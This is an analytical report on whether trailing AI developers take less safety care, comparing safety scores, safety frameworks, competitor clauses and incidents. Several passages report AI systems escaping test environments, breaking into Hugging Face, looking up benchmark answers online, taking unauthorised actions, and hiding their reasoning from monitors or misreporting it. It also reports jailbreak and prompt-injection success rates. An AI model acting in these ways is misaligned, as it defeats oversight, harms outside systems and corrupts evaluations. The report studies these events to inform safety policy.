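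The averages also hide large differences between tests. In the Center for AI Safety's test of whether attackers can misuse or mislead an AI agent, where lower scores are better, OpenAI scored 42, Anthropic 45 and Google 68, while the four trailing companies with results scored between 76 and 91, which fits the claim about laggards well. The divide was less clear in a test with hazardous virology questions. Anthropic scored 42, xAI 44 and OpenAI 84, while Google and the four other trailing companies all scored above 98. Lower scores are better here too, so they appear to be the percentages of questions that the models failed to refuse.

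Developers can also get good results on public tests by training their models for them. The Alibaba model that scored 0.98 on HELM Safety refused almost none of the virology questions. The experts treated good scores on these tests as a minimum standard rather than as proof that a model is safe in use.

A weaker model might fail a safety test because it is less capable overall, even if its developer was careful. The Center for AI Safety's tests partly avoid this problem because they focus on traits, such as honesty, that don't automatically improve as models become more capable.

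### Government tests of Chinese models

Tests from 2025 showed a much larger gap. In an early one, reported by Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, on DeepSeek's R1. All 50 worked, while other leading models resisted at least some. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey an attacker's hidden instructions.

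The American models that CAISI evaluated included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so openness alone is less likely to explain the difference, though the published averages don't separate gpt-oss from the closed models. CAISI is not neutral, since its job includes defending America's lead in AI, and the US commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But the gap between 94 and 8 percent is far too large to be explained by tone.

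By 2026 the results were mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, with or without a jailbreak. No publicly known attack took over an agent running on it. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and fewer than other Chinese models.

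CAISI's comparison favored the American companies. It tested their models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its paid service. This is a fair test of what a criminal could do with the downloaded model, but it may understate Z.ai's safety efforts because it leaves out any protections in the paid service.

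Capability doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because the American models in the safeguard tests included Claude Opus 4.6, which is about as good at cyber tasks as GLM-5.2.

Moonshot did worse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American institutes' tests. It is unclear whether Moonshot had become more or less careful, because CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking measured capability and political censorship but not resistance to misuse.

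Z.ai and Moonshot were both behind the American leaders, and in July 2026 Moonshot's model was the more capable of the two at cyber tasks. The two evaluations give no sign that Z.ai's safeguards were weaker than Moonshot's, so they don't support the idea that developers take less care the further they are behind the frontier. The evaluations used different tests, though, so they can't rank the companies precisely.

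### Incidents

The clearest evidence against a trailing developer concerns xAI. The experts gave it an F for current harms and cited reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children on a mass scale and to digitally undress people, including minors. This is stronger evidence of carelessness than a rare or surprising failure would be, because any developer of an image generator can foresee such abuse, and blocking it is among the most basic safeguards.

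But leading companies have had serious incidents too. A family has sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, alleging that the company removed safeguards over time. Google faces lawsuits over self-harm and deaths linked to chatbots. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, to look up the answers to a benchmark online.

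We can't use these cases to rank developers. A lawsuit is an allegation, and as with the airlines, the rate of failures is a better guide to care than the number. Calculating that rate would require a reliable count of how often people use each model for risky purposes, which nobody has. Mistral has few prominent incidents, but that may only mean that fewer people use its models or that fewer journalists watch it.

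One of Alibaba's AI agents acted without permission, and at least some of the experts thought the company handled the problem properly. This suggests that a developer's response to an incident may be a better guide to how careful it is than the incident itself.

### Country, openness and money

The leaders and laggards differ in nationality and openness as well as capability. All three leaders belong to American companies and keep their best models' parameters private. Of the six trailing companies, three are Chinese and one is French, and three (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) publish theirs.

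Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, because the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. It has a point on at least one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents users from removing its safeguards. No developer can promise that once it has released a model's parameters. Another indicator favours open models, though, because people can run them privately. Z.ai's open model also had the best AIR-Bench score of all, so open models don't have to behave badly by default. Mistral's low scores may reflect a deliberate choice to leave safeguards to its customers. In that case, the company might make the same choice if it were in the lead.

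Comparing similar companies is a better way to deal with these differences. Among the five American companies, the three leaders all outscored Meta and xAI. Among the six companies that keep their best models closed, the leaders also took the top three places, so neither nationality nor openness can explain the whole gap. But the groups are so small that, if capability had nothing to do with safety scores, the three leaders would still take the top three places one time in ten among the American companies and one time in twenty among the closed ones.

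As with the small airlines, lagging developers may score worse because they lack money rather than because they are rushing to catch up. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and could hardly pay for the testing that Google can. Meta fits this explanation, since it trails but has plenty of cash, and it scored highest among the laggards. Alibaba is a counterexample, because it is also large and wealthy but scored below Z.ai.

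The effect of founders' and executives' views is harder to separate from that of rank. The experts found Mistral the most dismissive of extreme risks, and a company whose leaders doubt a danger has little reason to test for it, whatever its rank. But a leader's concern about safety doesn't guarantee a good safety grade. Elon Musk personally supported a Californian AI safety bill, and xAI still received a failing grade.

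Z.ai and DeepSeek are the closest match in the table. Both are Chinese, both release their best models openly, and they had the same capability score in October. On safety, Z.ai scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47. Part of that difference may come from the questionnaire, which only Z.ai answered, but it still suggests that companies in nearly the same position can behave differently.

### Laggards that held something back

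In October 2026 Moonshot reduced a new model's hacking ability for the sake of safety by removing material about cyberattacks from its training before releasing it openly, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the material.

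The open model from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Moonshot therefore released a version that scored lower than DeepSeek's model even though it had one that scored higher. A company that would do anything to catch up would have released the higher-scoring version, at least when the test measures a skill that some customers, such as security firms, are willing to pay for.

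Moonshot gave up only some of the model's hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far better at exploiting flaws than Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. All of these figures come from Moonshot. The company also had reasons to look responsible. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes growing fears of AI-powered hacking as the background to the announcement, and in July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned American chips. Moonshot may have valued restraint over a few points on a test because of this political pressure.

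In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no other Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The delay probably cost Z.ai less than postponing the whole launch would have, because it had already introduced the model and could keep customers on its own service in the meantime.

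## Does an AI developer become less careful when it falls behind?

Moonshot and Z.ai both showed some restraint while they trailed the leaders, but one decision can't show whether a company has become more or less careful. Showing that requires a record of how the same company behaved at different points in the race.

A company that loosened its safeguards before it fell behind can't have done so because it was behind, though it may have been afraid of falling behind.

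### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not fully opened it to the public. That December, Google executives told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a start-up because its reputation would suffer more from a chatbot's mistakes.

In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its ethical reviews of new products. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested Bard had found it unreliable, and that a senior manager had overruled her team's warning that it wasn't ready. Google said Bard was a limited experiment and carried warnings.

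This episode fits the claim that laggards take more risk better than any other. Google fell behind, then made a written plan to accept more risk. But it fell behind partly because it had been cautious with a technology it already had.

If falling behind makes a company less careful, catching up should make it more careful again, but Google's later history gives little sign of that. Fortune (2025) contrasts Google's position after ChatGPT with its confident release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, which reached products with billions of users on the first day. Google said it had never deployed a model in its search engine faster. Gemini 3 topped the industry's leaderboards, so Google was deploying models faster as a leader than it had when it was behind. A fast rollout doesn't prove that testing was poor, and by then Google had a published safety framework, which it lacked in 2022. Google did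 keep Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for two weeks in autumn 2026, but it was slightly behind again at that point.

### OpenAI, first pursued and then overtaken

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

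OpenAI wasn't clearly behind at the time. City AM describes it as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, no rival had released a comparable model, and by spring 2025 Google had roughly caught up. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader will take less care as a rival approaches.

Other things had changed in those two years, though. OpenAI was releasing models much more often, and a small improvement on an existing model may need less testing than a new generation does. Automation must also have saved some time. But testing time fell by more than 95 percent, from six months to under a week, and the testers thought the cut went too far, with one calling it "reckless".

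OpenAI did fall behind that November, when Gemini 3 came out. Two weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to put off work on advertising and autonomous agents. Sun (2025), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI moved the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, up to December 9 from later that month.

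The model launched on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that it was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the code red as a way to speed up improvement in the areas that mattered most (Fortune, 2025).

Managers at OpenAI clearly felt they were behind, and they hurried. This looks like the problemistic search that Cyert and March described, in which a shortfall prompts a search for a quick remedy. But the work they are known to have postponed was commercial, and one of the delayed projects, autonomous agents, carries safety risks of its own. OpenAI also published its safety report on GPT-5.2 on launch day. It may have shortened the tests behind that report, but none of these accounts describes it doing so. The better-documented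 cut in testing came eight months earlier, when OpenAI was ahead of its competitors or level with them.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers when they came out in April 2025, and Meta spent heavily that summer to recruit researchers for a new laboratory. In July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in 2026 with a long safety report and kept the model's parameters private.

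Meta's grade on the AI Safety Index rose over the same period, and the Future of Life Institute also credits the company with paying outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta had plenty of money and had fallen behind rivals it had named, yet it disclosed more about its safety work than before, which counts against the idea that rich companies gamble when they fall short. However, safety may not have been Meta's main reason for keeping the model's parameters private, because doing so also stops rivals from copying the model.

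xAI's clearest lapse in documentation came when the company was near the frontier. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the model matched or beat its rivals on several well-known tests, but xAI didn't publish a safety report until 20 August, six weeks later.

xAI's lower grade in the summer 2026 index, when its Grok 4.3 was well behind the frontier, fits the claim, although not all of the fall may reflect less care. The evidence for that grade ends about two months before Grok 4.6 brought xAI back to the frontier, so the index can't show whether xAI became more careful once it had caught up.

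### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic was at or near the front when it made the change that critics cite most. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published safety framework, and removed a commitment that dated from 2023. Anthropic had committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

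Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons: its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition". Semafor reports an executive's view that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

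Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a future in which careful developers stop, careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Falling behind therefore can't have caused the policy change, but Anthropic gave the prospect of falling behind as part of its reason.

Anthropic weakened a promise about the future but kept its existing safeguards, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic recommended that the whole industry protect models from theft by hackers working for powerful states, but no longer promised to do so alone. In return, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some used only internally.

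Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy. They also note that the policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Even so, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have damaged its reputation.

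### Leaders that slowed down anyway

Within months, both leading developers had paused some of their work. Axios reported that OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training some unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links this pause to two incidents, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

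Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. These pauses show that leading developers can slow down, but incidents prompted them, so they give little evidence about how a developer's rank affects its caution.

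In November Anthropic went further, although no incident had prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers and users intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had the strongest public model at the time.

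Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic accepted a delay that no promise required, partly to improve the kind of security on which it had weakened its commitments. Anyone who judged its care by the text of its policy would have expected it not to delay.

The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, though. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says that smaller experiments continued and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) says that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, 11 days before the announcement, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company.

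### Clauses that depend on a rival's safeguards

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Such competitor clauses could spread one company's carelessness to others. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found the idea in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. The table gives the conditions as they stood then.

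| Company | When it added the idea | What it compares its own model with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023, for extreme emergencies; broadened October 2024 | A rival that has passed, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025; reworded September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards |
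| Meta | February 2025 | A world without Meta's model, in which the same disaster might still be possible |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools |

The last three companies use less direct wording. Meta, for example, counts a model as critically dangerous only if a particular disaster would not happen without it. If a rival's model could already make the disaster possible, Meta's model might not meet that definition, however dangerous it was.

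OpenAI set the strictest conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that if it relaxed its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

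The argument for these clauses is about marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company that blocks the same request spends money and annoys honest customers without making anyone much safer.

That argument holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model and can easily switch to it. A criminal may know only the most famous chatbot, or lack the computers to run an open-weight model. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. Williams and colleagues consider these conditions doubtful for deliberate misuse, and the argument is weaker still for accidents. If a missing safeguard seriously harms one user in a million each year, a rival with 10 million users will harm about 10 people a year. If a company with 500 million users then omits the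 same safeguard, it will harm about 500 more.

A second careless developer could roughly double the risk of losing control of an AI system. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

Even a company that accepts the argument has to find out what its rival has done. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and judging the danger of even one's own model can be hard. In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold. A company under pressure may also be too ready to believe that its rival is careless. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where no regulator would let an airline relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers.

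They also warn that the least responsible developer could set the standard for everyone, as in Polborn's model of dangerous technologies. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, so the rival's safeguards determine the minimum for OpenAI's. A rival can trigger the clause without matching OpenAI's best model, because the clause refers to fixed levels of capability. A developer four months behind could trigger it about four months after OpenAI reached the same level.

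Small steps can also add up, even if every company could honestly describe its own contribution as small. If six companies each relax a precaution twice a year, and each step raises the total risk by 3 percent, the risk is about 43 percent higher after a year.

### The 2026 wording

Anthropic's new policy turned its clause around. Before, it started from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from a lower level and promises more in particular circumstances. An appendix on competitors covers three:

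- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their protection and delay until it does.
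- If one competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard that covers only models that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic (2026) lists three revisions between April and May, and none of the changes it describes removes these promises. One revision clarifies that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

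The first promise requires Anthropic to take more care when it is far ahead than when it is level or behind, which comes close to writing the claim about laggards into company policy. But if American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote, Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, some citing competitors' actions. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported having the option to slow down or pause, but only if developers in several countries did so together. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that a rival could easily hide a training run. This argument is stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short delay,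 as Anthropic's decision in November suggests.

### Which way the episodes point

| Episode | Position beforehand | Change in safety conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Google, early 2023 | Behind in public products | Planned to accept more risk |
| OpenAI, reported April 2025 | Ahead or level, with rivals close | Much less time for testing |
| xAI, July 2025 | At or near the front | Safety report six weeks late |
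| OpenAI, December 2025 | Just overtaken | Earlier release, no reported cut in testing |
| Meta, 2025–26 | Behind | More disclosure, weaker pledge to pause |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | At or near the front | Weaker promise, same safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | In front | Delayed training |

Google in 2023 is the only clear case of a developer that became less careful after falling behind. Meta mostly became more careful as it fell behind. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all had safety lapses or weakened their safety promises while at or near the frontier, which suggests that having a close rival can put as much pressure on a developer as being behind.

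Some changes affected the leaders together, whichever of them was ahead. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, Google added one in February 2025 and OpenAI followed in April. The three held different positions in those six months, so a shared cause is more likely than three separate falls in rank. Tougher competition is one candidate, and the turn in American politics against AI regulation is another. (Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had the idea in their first frameworks, so they had no stricter version to weaken.)

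Several companies became more careful at about the same time in the second half of 2026. Z.ai delayed an open release in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were also pausing work, and Moonshot limited a model's hacking ability in October. Models had become much better at hacking, and some had acted outside their developers' control. A developer may therefore respond more to how dangerous its model is than to whether it is ahead of or behind its competitors.

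These episodes are also a biased sample, because reporters have more sources inside OpenAI than inside Mistral or DeepSeek. That alone could lead the record to overrepresent lapses by leading developers.

### When care affects rank

Being careful can also weaken a company's position. Google held back its chatbot in 2022 and lost the public lead to OpenAI. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

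Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag works out at 2 index points a month, which suggests that a six-week delay would set a developer back by roughly 3 points, about the gap between Google and the leaders in October 2026. If Anthropic drops to second place in spring because it spent six weeks on security, it will count as a careful developer that is behind in a simple comparison. Enough cases like this would hide any tendency of developers to take less care when they fall behind.

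Being careful can also help a company lead. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices once candidates told them this. Williams and colleagues describe a "trust premium" that may bring a careful company customers, partners and staff. Amodei has an interest in this view, and neither source measures the size of the effect. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened after it announced its delay, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do much damage, though share prices move for many reasons.

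If careful developers attract the best researchers, leaders will score well on safety even if falling behind has never made a developer less careful. This could explain part of the close correlation between developers' capabilities and their scores on the AI Safety Index. An opposing effect weakens the correlation, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### A study that could separate cause from effect

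A better study would collect every major release by the main developers, including the uneventful ones. For each release, researchers would record how far the developer had trailed the frontier in the previous month and how much care it took. They could then estimate

days of testing = company + month + *b* × months behind + *c* × capability of the model

The "company" term is each developer's usual amount of testing, so the study compares each developer with itself. The "month" term removes changes that affect all developers at once, such as a new law. The model's capability is included because a more dangerous model needs more testing. If the claim about laggards is right, *b* should be negative. A value of −5 would mean five fewer days of testing for each additional month behind.

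Leaders need a separate measure because they have nobody to catch up with. The researchers would record how far ahead each leader is of its closest competitor and check whether it shortens testing as that lead shrinks. Without this measure, OpenAI's cut to testing time in 2025 would look like a leader's carelessness, unrelated to the race.

Developers seldom publish how long they test their models. The delay between a model's release and its safety report is easier to find. It was 42 days for Grok 4 and zero for GPT-5.2. But a report published promptly can still describe hurried tests, and some developers publish no report. The measure also became less useful in 2026, when California began requiring large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could supply better data by recording the day testers received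 the final model and the day managers approved its release. Anthropic has begun giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's.

The study could address reverse causation by focusing on sudden changes in rank caused by a rival. OpenAI's caution did not determine when Google released Gemini 3, just as the oil producers in Cohn and Wardlaw's study of workplace injuries did not set the oil price. Researchers could compare how long OpenAI tested similar models shortly before and after that release. They should also date each model from the end of its training, so that long testing doesn't count as lag.

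Nine developers with six major releases a year would provide 162 releases in three years. If half came from developers that were behind, and testing times typically varied by about 20 days around the average, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about nine days. In practice, the difference would have to be somewhat larger, because releases by the same company resemble each other. The study would easily detect a cut in testing from months to days, but it would probably miss a two-day cut to a two-week test.

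## Do the leaders create more danger even if they take more care?

Counting days of testing would show which developers take more care, but not which ones put people in more danger. A rough way to compare danger is to multiply three quantities:

expected harm = chance that safeguards fail × harm per person if they fail × number of people within reach

Of the factors that determine danger, only the chance of failure depends mainly on how much care a developer takes. In the invented example below, the leader's safeguards fail a quarter as often as the laggard's. But the leader's model reaches three times as many people and, because it is more capable, does three times as much harm when its safeguards fail.

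| Developer | Chance of failure in a year | Harm per person | People within reach | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard | 8% | $100 | 10 million | $80 million |
| Leader | 2% | $300 | 30 million | $180 million |

The leader creates more than twice as much expected harm in total as the developer behind it, even though the expected cost to each person within reach of its model is lower, at $6 instead of $8.

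The leader's harm multiplied by its reach is nine times the laggard's, so the two create equal danger when the leader's safeguards fail one-ninth as often, or about 0.9 percent of the time. If the leader's failure rate stays at a quarter of the laggard's, the danger is equal when the leader's harm multiplied by its reach is four times the laggard's, for example when its model is twice as harmful and reaches twice as many people.

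Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer, and they affect one another, since a more capable model may be better at getting around its safeguards. A model's reach can also exceed its number of customers, because one criminal with one copy could reach more people than most AI products do. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the software of most of the organisations it works with on security could affect more than 100 million people.

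### A better-behaved model that carried more risk

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the best-aligned the company had trained, by essentially all available measures. It also rates the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos rarely misbehaved, but it was so good at hacking that a single lapse could do serious damage. For example, if lapses become half as common but each does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by half.

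Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave Mythos only to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Its safety framework did not require this restriction, so the decision depended on its managers' judgement. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, thought restricting access was a reasonable trade-off to give defenders more time.

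The restriction didn't last long. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public could use a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had added safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or get sensitive biological information.

A company has some reason to exaggerate how powerful its model is, but outside tests support much of what Anthropic said about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in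 simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos was the first model to complete one of these simulations, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But Quinn reports that the institute could not tell whether Mythos could do much against well-defended systems.

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then concluded that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both leaders took more care as their models became more dangerous. It is harder to judge whether they took enough, because there was no earlier model of similar strength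 to compare with.

### Models that stay inside the company

Keeping a model private means fewer people use it, but the model can still act on the company's own systems and, if it gets out, on other people's. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the company published the model's safety report. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's internal systems, which it had never done before. It still found problems in its safety processes after staff had used the model, and early versions took some reckless actions.

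By August Anthropic had an even better model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, generating data and running agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems that summer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, by contrast, escaped only to look up test answers. Three incidents can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that the same kind of failure does more harm when the model is stronger.

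*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at the companies described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

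OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The two dozen sources were anonymous and too few to show how common the fear is among thousands of employees. But they had seen tests that outsiders could not see, and Anthropic conceded the main point, that internal use carries risks of its own.

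One of those risks is that AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and, in findings published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast.

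Faster progress leaves less time to understand each model before the next one arrives. If a thorough round of tests takes six weeks and the pace of progress has doubled, the models in training will be twice as far ahead of the tested one when the tests end. Anthropic's safety framework has a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

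However, acceleration is a warning sign rather than a measure of harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### Can the company with the best safety grade be unsafe?

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control. The center's more specific charges were that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin,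 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

One signatory was Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Four months earlier, the institute's index had given Anthropic the highest safety grade of any company. The two judgements are compatible, because the index mostly grades how much care companies take rather than how much danger they create.

The list of signatories is weak evidence about how large the danger is. The signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they probably signed for different reasons. Some have competing interests, such as Thomas Wolf, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI. The signatories also didn't compare the danger Anthropic creates with the danger created by developers further behind.

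Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). That may well be true, but the leader in the example also had stronger safeguards. A better defence is that someone less careful would otherwise build the same model. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

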